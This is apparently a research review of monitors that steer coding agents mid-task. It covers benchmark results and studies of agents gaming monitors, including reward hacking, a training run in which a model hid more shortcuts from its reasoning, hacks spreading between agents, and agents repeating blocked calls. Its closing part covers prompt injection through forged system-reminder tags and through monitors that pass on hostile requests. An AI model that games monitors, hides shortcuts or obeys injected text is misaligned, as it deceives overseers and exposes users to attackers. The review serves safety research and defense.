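For the main test, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and GPT-5.2 as the monitor. They ran the agent in two harnesses. In mini-swe-agent, the agent does everything through shell commands, while Moatless gives it 11 specialised tools for tasks such as searching, editing and testing. The periodic monitor stands in for Wink, except that the agent waits for each check to finish.

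| Monitor | Solved in mini-swe-agent | Solved in Moatless |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.00% | 24.00% |
| Fixed messages when a rule fires | 24.00% | 25.67% |
| LivePlan | 26.67% | 35.33% |
| Advice every 3 steps | 33.33% | 33.00% |
| Advice every 5 steps | 34.00% | 30.67% |
| Advice every 7 steps | 26.33% | 31.00% |
| Cadence | 42.33% | 39.67% |

With Cadence, the agent solved 127 tasks in mini-swe-agent, compared with 51 alone, and 119 in Moatless, compared with 72. Token use per task fell from 1.42 million to 1.03 million in mini-swe-agent, partly because runs became shorter, but rose from 0.32 million to 0.48 million in Moatless.

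Chance can't explain gains this large, but it could explain some of the differences between monitors. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, even with the setting meant to remove randomness. Cadence's 4.3-point lead over LivePlan in Moatless is within that range and was not statistically significant in Wang and colleagues' own test. Cadence's leads over the other monitors were significant in both harnesses.

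The gain depends heavily on the agent's model. In mini-swe-agent, with GPT-5.2 still as the monitor, Cadence raised the success rate from 37.67% to 52.67% when the agent used Qwen3-Coder, but only from 48.33% to 53.00% when it used GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues partly attribute the smaller gain to GPT-5-mini's short runs, which allowed about three checks instead of seven.

A stronger agent also has fewer failures to fix, but this can explain only part of the difference. The gain equaled 31% of the tasks that Gemini had failed alone, 24% for Qwen3-Coder, and only 9% for GPT-5-mini. Perhaps GPT-5.2's feedback helps less when the agent is closer to it in ability. The comparisons don't include GPT-5.2 working alone, so it's unclear how much of any gain comes from supervision and how much from a stronger coding model supplying the answer.

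The interval experiment used the same monitor and tasks with GPT-5-mini, so its results can also be compared with Cadence's. The agent solved at least 165 tasks (55%) with plain advice every three steps and 159 with Cadence. That difference is too small to mean much, so Cadence's advantage for this agent was that it used about 20% fewer tokens.

### Schedule against type of correction

Unlike periodic advice, Cadence varies the interval between checks and can discard a step. Wang and colleagues tested variants with only one of these features, using Gemini 2.5 Flash in mini-swe-agent. The table shows those results alongside the results for the periodic monitors from the main test.

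| Schedule | Advisory corrections only | Advisory or replacement corrections | Tokens per task with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 steps | 33.33% | 45.67% | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 34.00% | 42.00% | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 26.33% | 33.33% | 1.03 million |
| Adaptive | 35.00% | 42.33% | 1.03 million |

Letting the monitor discard steps added 7 to 12 points on every schedule. Replacing a fixed five-step interval with the adaptive one added a point or less. Checking every three steps with both types of correction scored highest, though its lead over Cadence was not significant (p = 0.24). An operator who cares only about solving tasks therefore has little reason to prefer the adaptive schedule. Its benefit is that it needed less than half as many checks as the three-step schedule and 13% fewer tokens.

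Wang and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with the seven-step schedule, which used the same number of tokens as Cadence but had a success rate nine points lower. This suggests that the timing of a limited number of checks matters. But the adaptive schedule was sensitive to its settings. When the interval grew by 6 after each piece of advice instead of 2, the success rate fell to 34.00%. With that setting, a run that receives only advice has checks at steps 5, 16 and 33, so an error at step 7 can go unnoticed for nine steps. The standard setting also did best of the five that Wang and colleagues tried on these 300 tasks, so some of its lead over the seven-step schedule may be luck.

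Replacement corrections probably help more because they prevent work that the agent would later have to undo. They are also the only kind that can help when the agent is about to finish, since advice attached to a completed submission comes too late. In one task from Django, a Python web framework, deleting a record was supposed to clear its identifier. Django deletes some records by a standard route and others by a faster one. The agent had put its fix in the standard route, but the affected records use the fast one. When the agent tried to submit, the monitor discarded the submission and told the agent to change the fast route. The agent then solved the task.

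That rescue required a check at the moment the agent submitted its work. The checking schedule doesn't guarantee this, so a designer should add a check whenever the agent tries to finish.

Two experts read all 246 successful Cadence runs and judged that a correction was decisive in 112 of them. The decisive correction was a replacement correction in 88 of those runs. The agent had failed 90 of the 112 tasks when working alone. But Cadence solved 123 more tasks than the unmonitored agents did, so at least 33 of the runs that succeeded where the agent alone had failed contained no correction that the experts considered decisive. Luck may explain some of these, and the combined effect of smaller pieces of advice may explain others.

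### The dispute with LivePlan

Wang and colleagues mainly object that LivePlan's rules can't detect errors of reasoning. When they ran it in mini-swe-agent, 152 of the 300 tasks failed, and no rule fired in 35 of those. In those 35 runs, the agents went through the expected phases without looping, but changed the wrong code, wrote faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem.

LivePlan never intervened in 35 of the 152 failed runs (23%), which is a weakness. In the other 117, it intervened and the agent still failed, so better detection alone would not have helped.

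The two groups' results also differ on periodic checks. Rules beat advice given every five steps with all of Liu and colleagues' agents, but in Wang and colleagues' test they did so only in Moatless. Wang and colleagues suggest that a rule can easily identify the purpose of a Moatless tool, whereas one shell command might read a file, edit it or run a test. The rules may therefore have misclassified the agent's actions in mini-swe-agent. Periodic advice also gave that agent more help, with about ten messages per run compared with two from LivePlan. In each study the researchers' own monitor performed best, and nobody has yet compared the two independently.

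Later evidence supports Liu and colleagues' worry that a model judging a run will find problems that aren't there. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first mistake in records of coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. Two GPT-6 models each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

False alarms may do less harm than this suggests if the agent only has to choose again. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Cadence that discarded the proposed step at every check, even when the monitor rated the agent as on track. It solved 38.00% of tasks, more than twice as many as the agent alone and slightly more than the version that only gave advice. *Learning When and How to Intervene* reports similar evidence for a monitor that checks every proposed action and can let one pass without comment. Two versions with different training raised fewer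 false alarms but missed more real errors. Agents solved 34% and 36% of 50 tasks with them, compared with 44% with the full version. An agent can often ignore a mistaken objection, but a bad action that the monitor misses goes ahead.

The same study shows how much good judgement matters. A critic that used a very small model without special training intervened every five steps, and only 3 of its 284 interventions were useful. It rescued one run and spoiled six. The study's own monitor, a trained model of the same size, made 242 interventions, of which 109 were useful and 27 harmful. It rescued eight runs and spoiled one. The result shows that a schedule can't make up for poor judgement, but it doesn't show that periodic checks are bad, because the two also differed in how often they checked.

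A designer can also limit false alarms directly. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a monitor that learns its rules from past runs and has a cap on mistaken interventions. On SWE-bench Lite, the monitor reduced a small agent's token use by 34% with a false-positive rate of 13.64%.

### Who was at fault in 284 failures

Even with Cadence, the agents failed 354 times across the two harnesses. Wang and colleagues set aside the 70 runs that had used up all their steps and looked for the main cause of the other 284. They blamed the agent only if it had failed to carry out correct advice that the monitor gave in time, and otherwise blamed the monitor.

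| Main cause of the failure | At fault | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis of the problem | Monitor | 76 | 26.8% |
| Right diagnosis, but faulty or vague advice | Monitor | 65 | 22.9% |
| Run ended before the first check | Monitor | 23 | 8.1% |
| Good advice only partly carried out | Agent | 112 | 39.4% |
| Good advice ignored | Agent | 8 | 2.8% |

Late checks are a small part of the problem by this count. All 23 cases occurred in Moatless, where an agent can call several tools in one step and finish before step 5. Counting tool calls as well as steps would fix most of them. But the count includes only runs that ended before any check, not longer runs in which a check came too late to help.

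Wrong diagnoses and poor advice together account for half of the failures, which suggests that a better monitor would help more than a better schedule. Training may be one way to improve the monitor. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critic models to give clear, correct guidance. It reports that they raised the success rates of six coding agents by 5.6% to 16.0%. But when *Learning When and How to Intervene* tested one of these critics on two other agents, the number of solved tasks changed by no more than two in any comparison.

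In the largest category, the agent only partly carried out good advice. This matches what Liu and colleagues found in the runs that LivePlan spoiled, and Jiang and colleagues saw models resist clear feedback on ordinary questions. The agent may not be solely to blame, here or in the LivePlan runs, because the monitor may have asked for too much at once.

The two people who assigned blame agreed almost perfectly, but they could both have been wrong about the cause. Shen and colleagues tested judgements like these by restarting agents many times from different points in failed runs and measuring how each step changed the chance of success. A human annotator had marked the first mistake in some of these runs, and at 5 of the 10 marked steps they tested, the chance of success had not fallen. This criticism applies only partly to Wang and colleagues, because they asked who was at fault, not which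 step was decisive. Still, their exact percentages are less certain than the annotators' agreement suggests.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to handle advice that the agent only partly follows. The monitor would keep a list of the problems it has raised and block submission until the agent has fixed them all. In the refund run, the monitor might have asked the agent to correct the tax on full and partial refunds and add a test for each. If the agent fixed only full refunds and tried to submit, the monitor would discard the submission and list the missing work. This would combine the type of correction that helped most in Cadence's tests with a check before submission, when an incomplete fix can still be caught.

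## Whether agents game the monitor: Google's penalised training run and other evidence

An agent could game Wang and colleagues' proposed list of unfixed problems, much as students game tutors, by clearing items without fixing anything. For instance, it could add a refund test that passes whatever the code does. The monitor would then count the problem as fixed, although the shop would still charge the tax twice.

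An agent might come to game the monitor in three ways. It could adapt within a run, after reading the monitor's earlier messages. It could pick up the habit from notes left by earlier runs. Or a developer could train the model with rewards that depend on the monitor's verdict, which changes its weights. The evidence is strongest for training and weakest for adaptation within a run, although that is the only one of the three possible for an agent with fixed weights and no notes.

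### Google's penalised run

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, gives each attempt a reward, and adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

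The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage. The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

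The 61% is a fall in vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model openly took 61% fewer hacks. The last row is a share of the hacks, not of all tasks. If the features in the first row track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. On this rough estimate, hacks the model didn't mention quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80.

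A simple calculation shows how a penalty can do this. Suppose a successful shortcut earns 1 point, and the grader subtracts $\lambda$ if it detects the shortcut. It does so with probability $q_o$ when the reasoning mentions the shortcut openly and $q_s$ when the reasoning is silent about it. The expected rewards are

$$1 - \lambda q_o \quad \text{(open)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \lambda q_s \quad \text{(silent)}.$$

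A grader that reads the reasoning will catch shortcuts more often when the reasoning mentions them. Suppose the penalty is $\lambda = 1$ and the grader catches open shortcuts with probability $q_o = 0.9$ and silent ones with probability $q_s = 0.3$ (all invented values). An open shortcut then receives an average reward of 0.1, and a silent one 0.7. If honest attempts succeed half the time, their average reward is 0.5, so training favours the silent shortcut. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because the updates reinforce whichever attempts happened to mention less.

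In a comparable run after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in hacking vocabulary, but not that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, since reinforcement learning can make shortcuts more common whenever they are rewarded.

Unlike the penalty in Google's training run, a steering message sent during a task subtracts no reward and changes no weights. If a monitor tells an agent, "You wrote that you would skip the tests. Run them," the agent might avoid writing such a sentence again, but only while the message is in its context. The next run starts without it. Google's result came from many weight updates that all pushed in the same direction, so it doesn't show that messages without a penalty make agents hide their shortcuts.

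Gaming the monitor becomes relevant if a developer later trains on the monitored runs, even without an explicit penalty. If the developer discards the runs that the monitor flagged and trains a model to imitate the rest, the model will be trained on any shortcuts the monitor missed.

### Rewards that include the monitor's verdict

Penalising only the agent's output avoids direct pressure on its reasoning, but the model can still learn to satisfy the monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. The model answered without written reasoning and earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. In some runs, a monitor penalised suspected shortcuts, using either a language-model judge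 or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations). Most of the penalised runs still ended in reward hacking.

For comparison, they simulated monitors that knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The 90% case can be worked out from the rewards. With a 3-point penalty, a shortcut earned on average

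$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8,$$

while an honest attempt, with a 35% chance of solving the problem and a 10% chance of a false alarm, earned

$$0.35 \times 3 + 0.5 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25.$$

Honest work therefore earned more reward on average, and the model could not change this because random errors have no pattern to learn. But a real monitor makes some mistakes consistently. Once the model learns to produce a kind of answer that the monitor misclassifies, a penalty becomes less likely and the shortcut again earns more reward. So a monitor's accuracy on old runs is a poor guide to how accurate it will be when a model is trained against it.

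Other experiments had more success with penalties. *hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in a setting where, without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions were cheats. Subtracting a monitor's score from the reward with a large weight cut this to 1–5%, but small weights did not suppress the cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a flat penalty for detected hacks also let the model's real performance recover and keep improving. The benefit carried over to two programming benchmarks, where the hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

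The accuracy of the signal probably explains part of the disagreement. The penalty in *Countdown-Code* required knowing the true reward or whether the model had hacked, which few operators would know for everyday work. The strength of the penalty matters too. Wong and colleagues found that stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but that the model was more likely to learn to avoid detection when the monitor dominated the reward.

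Making honest work easier also reduced reward hacking. Without a monitor, all ten runs on hard problems ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on easier ones. Giving agents useful advice during training might have a similar effect, since it would make honest attempts succeed more often, but none of these studies tried it.

### Shortcuts that notes pass on

Gaming can also build up across runs while the model's weights stay fixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of an agent that looks for software defects. A language-model judge scored the agent's explanations and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those words. The score rose, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before, and every later run began with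 that prompt.

Agents can also learn shortcuts from one another. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained agents that learned to pass a weak test program without solving the task. They then gave other models some of these agents' code from different tasks as reference material. Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 51.5% of its submissions when given three examples from one of the trained agents, and in 84.9% when given ten. GPT-5.5's rate stayed below 1% throughout.

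Some weaker models may have been unable to copy the trick, but GPT-5.5 is capable, so its low rate is probably not due to a lack of ability. On hard tasks, the hacks persisted in several chains of agents after the trained agent had left. Hu and colleagues also observed the hacks spreading through shared memory.

These shortcuts exploited a test program rather than a monitor's advice, but notes from monitored runs could carry similar ones. For example, Sentry's playbook could admit a lesson that only makes an agent appear to have recovered, because Sentry's verifier has no access to the benchmark's score. This can't have happened often enough to cancel the benefit, since the playbook raised scores on new tasks. A stricter entry test would still be sensible, such as the one in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), where the memory system keeps an item only if it predicts that having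 the item available will improve a later outcome.

### Adapting to a judge within a run

The clearest early evidence of gaming without training or notes comes from an essay-writing experiment in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan et al., 2024). One language model repeatedly revised an essay in response to another's scores and comments. When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, human ratings fell in the last round while the judge's scores held steady. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens through the text the model reads.

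Pan and colleagues found gaming more likely when the model writing an essay and the model judging it could see the same conversation history. They attribute this to the two making similar mistakes about what is good, so edits that make the essay worse can look like improvements to both. This could also happen with steering messages, because a monitor reads much of what the agent reads and some operators use one model in both roles. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and both GPT-4 and the other model tested are now old.

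The problem persists to some degree in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models incorrect test cases and let them revise their code but not the tests. Even the latest models it examined were sensitive to the incorrect feedback and often showed what the paper classes as in-context reward hacking.

That label is debatable for an agent under a monitor. If a monitor wrongly tells an agent that `refunds.py` should add tax, and the agent obeys, the intervention is harmful, but the agent may have trusted the monitor. A designer who treats this as gaming would watch the agent more closely, when the better remedy is to let it check the advice and disagree.

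*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) has agents play several games in a row with full memory of the earlier ones, and measures hacking over the whole series because hacking often starts only after the agent has accumulated context. A ten-step test of a monitor could therefore miss gaming that would appear by step 100. None of these experiments included a monitor correcting an agent during a long task, so it is unknown how often agents respond to steering messages by gaming the monitor.

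### The agent that repeats a blocked action

An agent that proposes the same forbidden action five times, until LivePlan's limit lets it through, is gaming the monitor only if it repeats the action because repetition works. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to the agent "either being unable to follow the advice or choosing not to", but their results don't show which.

Agents often repeat themselves when there is nothing to gain. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents made an identical tool call at least three turns in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of its samples and another in 28.9%. In one run, the agent was trying to give up and was still saying so at turn 71, which looks like incapacity.

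The monitor itself can make an agent unable to comply. *MENTOR* (2026) examined safety checks that block tool calls, and found agents repeating a blocked call, or trying other forbidden ones, until their budget ran out. In one run the check blocked all 50 calls, including harmless lookups, and gave the same reason each time, which was sometimes wrong. That agent would have been stuck even if it was willing to comply. *MENTOR* avoids this problem by suggesting an exact call that the rules allow.

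Explaining the refusal helps too. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and added a hint, using five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. With the explanation, agents repeated fewer blocked calls and recovered from 48 refusals instead of 34. Four of the five models also completed more tasks. Agents must therefore have repeated some blocked calls because they didn't know what was wrong.

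Other agents receive a clear message and disregard it. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool explained that it would not return results for questions that had no answer in its sources. Three models then declined to answer 83.7% of these questions, up from 24.4%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%, although an instruction in the prompt raised this to 17.3%. They were able to decline, but the tool's refusal seldom led them to do so. Search-R1, a model trained to search but never rewarded for answering "unknown", declined less than 1% of the time.

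Search-R1 shows that a response shaped by training is not necessarily "gaming". After the refusal, the model did nothing to satisfy the tool. It kept answering as before, and 94% of its answers were wrong.

A designer can tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the agent still repeats the blocked action.

| Why the agent repeats the action | What should reduce the repetition |
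|---|---|
| It doesn't know what the monitor requires | Naming the broken rule or a permitted action |
| It cannot make use of the feedback | A more capable model or human help, since a clearer message changes little |
| It gives the monitor little weight | The same instruction in the system prompt or a user message |
| It has learned that repetition works | Never letting a repeated action through, though a trained habit may take time to fade |

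An agent is unlikely to learn about LivePlan's limit in its first run, because it must be blocked five times before discovering that the next attempt succeeds. It could learn this over many training runs, which is another reason to call a human after several rejections instead of running the action.

### Training agents to follow corrections

Liu and colleagues want developers to reward agents for following guidance, partly because rewarding only final success may encourage fragile, barely tested solutions. Google, by contrast, declines to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidentally penalised training run as an example of why.

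The two positions are compatible in principle, since Liu and colleagues want to reward the agent's actions and Google wants to leave its written reasoning alone. If the monitor asks for a test of partial refunds, the harness can check that the agent ran one without reading its reasoning. But if a language model judges compliance from the whole trajectory, the reward also depends on what the agent writes. An agent could then earn credit by writing that it had followed the advice and would lose credit for writing that it had doubts, so training would again change what it admits to.

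Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not protect it completely. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which found that penalising written reasoning can make it less open while leaving the shortcuts in place. They also cite later work by Drori and colleagues, which found signs that penalising outputs alone can have a similar effect, perhaps because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the outputs.

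Compliance is also a problematic goal because it is a proxy for good work. Liu and colleagues scored how closely agents followed a standard plan of locating, reproducing, fixing and checking a bug. Successful runs scored higher, but as with the Help Tutor's rules, that doesn't mean enforcing the plan would help. LivePlan's successful runs sometimes lost points for straying from the plan, apparently because the advisor had suggested useful extra steps such as more regression tests. A reward based on that score would have discouraged those steps.

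The way a developer combines the two goals also matters. Let $R$ be 1 if the fix passes tests the agent cannot see and 0 otherwise, let $C$ be the share of the advice that the agent carried out, and let $\beta$ be the weight on compliance. Two possible rewards are

$$R + \beta C \qquad \text{and} \qquad R\,(1 + \beta C).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the monitor's advice is wrong. An agent that follows it completely and breaks the fix earns 0.5 under the first formula and 0 under the second. An agent that ignores the advice and fixes the bug earns 1 under both. The second formula therefore never rewards following advice that ruins the result, though it still adds a little reward for following pointless advice in a successful run. Including some deliberately wrong advice in training would show whether the agent had learned to judge corrections or just to obey them.

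Neither formula has been tried on LivePlan. Measuring the effect of each part of the reward would help settle the argument. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. For now, Google's run is a strong reason not to score the reasoning and a weaker reason not to reward compliance that the harness can verify from actions.

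### Tests that would detect gaming

Withholding the monitor's messages in a random subset of runs, as Wink's developers did in shadow mode, shows what the messages change. If agents run more tests when they receive messages but fix no more bugs, they may be running the tests to satisfy the monitor. This comparison only detects adaptation within a run. An agent that has learned from training or notes to satisfy the monitor may do so whether or not it receives a message.

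An agent's behaviour is harder to interpret when the monitor stops sending messages partway through a run. If the agent goes back to skipping tests, it may have been complying only while watched, but *AgentTether* found that agents also break instructions as a run goes on. To tell these explanations apart, a designer could stop only the checks and keep the earlier advice visible to the agent.

Scoring the agent with a new monitor may not reveal gaming, because another language model may share the original monitor's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues tried this with runs in which the training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%. A better second signal relies on a different kind of evidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces where each value in an answer came from, and distinguishes values that a program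 computed during the run from values that the agent typed in. A correct total that was not computed is suspicious, even if the agent's explanation is convincing.

The most direct check is whether the work is correct. Hu and colleagues ran each solution through the weak test program and a strict one on which the known tricks did not work. They counted a solution as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed the strict one. Requiring all three reduces false accusations, since a genuine attempt can fail a strict test for unrelated reasons.

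Designers can also plant a shortcut and see which agents take it. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents improve a machine-learning program and can access the test answers, but the instructions forbid using them except through the official scorer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants automatically detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them. The prompt's warnings don't cover some of these shortcuts, which matters because a monitor's rules will also be incomplete.

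The same method would work for a monitor. A designer could add an empty test, `test_refund_tax`, that always passes to the shop's project, and have the monitor require a refund test before submission. Some agents will run the empty test by mistake even when the monitor gives no feedback. If agents rely on it much more often when the monitor requires a test, and neither fix the bug nor write a real test, the requirement is causing them to game the monitor.

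A score that rises without better work is weaker evidence of gaming than it seems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a scoring rule that rewarded finding every relevant item, so an agent could earn full marks by returning everything. The rule's developer withdrew it the next day and warns against treating every rising score as active gaming. Small tests can also mislead. If half of 200 runs succeed with the monitor and half of 200 succeed without it, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way. MiniMax's whole gain from LivePlan would fall within that margin, so a designer who saw fewer warnings and no better results could easily mistake a useful monitor for one that agents had learned to game.

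## Fake and contaminated corrections: the system-reminder channel

A monitor's corrections work only if the agent gives them some weight, which gives outsiders a reason to forge them. Wink puts its corrections between "system-reminder" tags, and Claude Code does the same with text from a developer's scripts. An outsider who can insert text between such tags, or influence what the monitor writes there, may get the agent to carry out a request because it appears to come from the operator (the company or person running the agent).

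### Why anyone can copy a tag

The harness gives the model the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the agent's earlier output and the contents of files and web pages as a single stream of text, and the model has to work out who wrote each part. The markers between turns help because the provider's software normally inserts them as special codes that ordinary text cannot produce. A system-reminder tag, however, is ordinary text in angle brackets. It marks a message from the harness only by convention, and a web page, bug report or code comment can contain the same characters.

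Suppose a customer types a system-reminder tag into a bug report, and the harness returns that report to the refund agent as a tool result. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, when a developer's script runs before or after a tool call, Claude Code places the script's reminder next to the tool result. A genuine reminder and the customer's imitation could therefore reach the model almost side by side.

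Keeping the reminder format secret wouldn't protect it for long. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes attacks on six popular coding agents, including Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. The researchers first extracted system prompts, then planted instructions in tool descriptions and tool results, which let them run their own code remotely on major agents. An attacker who can read the system prompt may learn what a genuine reminder looks like.

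### The instruction hierarchy

These attacks are prompt injections. An injection is direct if the attacker writes to the model as a user, and indirect if the attacker's text is in material the agent reads while working for someone else.

Developers try to make models resist injection by training them on an instruction hierarchy. The model learns to rank text by its source, typically system text first, then the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and tool results. When two instructions conflict, it should follow the one from the higher-ranked source.

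In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's character, Askell and Carlsmith explain that Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, though the order is not strict. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should take note of them without following them directly.

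A monitor has no clear place in this order. Askell and Carlsmith want a copy of Claude that delegates work to another copy to treat what comes back as information, not as instructions. A monitor is often a second model too, but the harness may present its output as if it came from the operator. The correction's rank then depends on where the harness puts it, even if the monitor based it on a stranger's web page.

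Some evidence suggests that models give more weight to higher-ranking text. In the search experiment described earlier, an instruction in the prompt influenced two Claude models more than the search tool's refusal did, and other models followed a new user turn more readily than inline text. Neither result shows how well models keep to this ranking when an attacker tries to break it.

### Imitation

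The simplest attack is to imitate the monitor's messages, and tests of prompt injection already include similar disguises. *SIEVE* (2025) evaluates a defence with four kinds of injected text from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. All four contain the same harmful request, but one states it openly, one adds an order to ignore earlier instructions, one imitates a system message, and one is written as an urgent note from the user. Because only the framing differs, researchers could also use the set to measure how much more effective an attack becomes when it imitates a trusted source.

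*IterInject* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises an injection in response to feedback, and its successful examples include imitations of system reminders. These examples show that a defence must cope with attackers who can try again, though they don't show how often a forged reminder would work.

An agent in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) refused more than 14 variations of a similar attack. Someone other than its owner tried to make it broadcast a malicious message to other agents. The attempts used encoded text, instructions inside images, fake configuration changes and tags that supposedly carried special privileges. The agent called the tags "words in angle brackets".

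This result is encouraging, but it comes from one agent dealing with a person whose requests were openly suspicious. A forged reminder in a file that the agent needs for its work may be harder to recognise. The agent's answer would also be wrong under Wink, where words in angle brackets carry the operator's corrections. An agent that dismissed all tags would be safe from this kind of forgery but also ignore its monitor's corrections.

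### What Anthropic tells Claude about reminders

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its consumer apps, and these address forged reminders directly. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, Anthropic tells Claude that the company may send it a reminder when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The prompt lists six kinds, including a cyber warning, an ethics reminder and a reminder for long conversations. Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the user's message, so Claude can't reject a reminder just because it appears there.

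Claude can test a reminder without knowing who wrote it, because Anthropic promises in the prompt never to send one that reduces Claude's restrictions or asks it to act against its values. Anthropic also warns that users can add tags to their messages and claim they come from Anthropic, so Claude should treat tags in the user's turn with caution. The same passage appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September.

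The test only works against forgeries that would loosen restrictions. A fake reminder telling Claude to be more careful would pass, and Askell and Carlsmith accept this. In their example, an operator allows Claude to curse, and then text purportedly from the operator appears in the user's turn and forbids cursing. Claude can obey the text because it would stop cursing if the user asked.

An undated copy of the coding agent Claude Code's prompt, which a third party published as *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, tells the model that tool results and user messages may include system-reminder tags, and that these tags "contain information from the system". It also tells the model to flag any suspected prompt injection in a tool result. If a planted tag arrives in a tool result, the model must decide whether to treat it as information from the system or flag it as an injection.

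The prompt may have changed since someone copied it, and other instructions may resolve the conflict. Willison points out that Anthropic hasn't published important parts of the system prompt, even for its consumer apps. The public documents therefore show what Anthropic intends, but not everything a deployed model reads about reminders.

### Contamination

An attacker who can trick the monitor into writing a reminder doesn't need to forge one. This can happen when the monitor reads hostile material while checking the agent, treats a request in it as part of the task, and passes the request on as a correction.

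*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer that reads the results of the agent's tool calls before writing its advice in free text. A stranger's request in those results could therefore end up in the advice, and since the engineer never sees the advice, there is little chance that anyone would notice.

LivePlan's advisor has a similar weakness because it reads the task description and the agent's recent steps. Suppose that at step 3 of the refund run, the agent opens a bug report containing a request that whoever fixes the bug copy the customer database to an outside address. The agent correctly treats the report as information and ignores the request. It then gets stuck rereading `refunds.py`, which triggers a rule, and the harness calls the advisor.

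The rule has worked, but the advisor now has to suggest a next step, and the report contains one that the agent hasn't taken. If the advisor recommends copying the database to reproduce the bug, the harness delivers that as a correction. The agent then receives a customer request it had already rejected, this time as advice from the monitor. Because the advisor has reworded the request, a filter that looks for fake tags or typical attack phrases won't catch it. At the next check, the advisor reads its own latest advice and may repeat the request.

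The task description is also a risk. For a coding agent, it may be a software issue, which outsiders can often file. If an operator sends public issues straight to an agent, any hostile text in them reaches the advisor at every call.

A rough calculation shows what this can add to the risk. Let $a$ be the chance that the agent obeys a planted request when it reads it in a tool result, $m$ the chance that the monitor repeats it, and $b$ the chance that the agent obeys a correction. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

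$$1 - (1-a)(1-mb).$$

Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that an agent obeys 1% of planted requests but follows 90% of corrections, and that the monitor repeats one planted request in 20 as a correction. The attack then succeeds about 5.5% of the time, more than five times as often as without the monitor. Training the agent to better resist injected tool results would hardly help, because most of the risk now comes through the monitor.

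In the closest real test, the AI Now Institute built a proof-of-concept prompt injection attack on Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) while they looked for vulnerabilities in other people's code. The attack got the agents to run unauthorised code. A monitor that only writes advice can't run code itself, but the attack shows that a model asked to inspect material for danger can still be manipulated by that material.

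A harness can also give hostile text more authority without a second model. Cisco studied the memory files in which Claude Code keeps notes between sessions. In the version it tested, Claude Code put the first 200 lines of these files directly into the system prompt, so anyone who could change a memory file could write in the most trusted part of the agent's input. A monitor's stored lessons could cause the same problem if any came from a contaminated correction.

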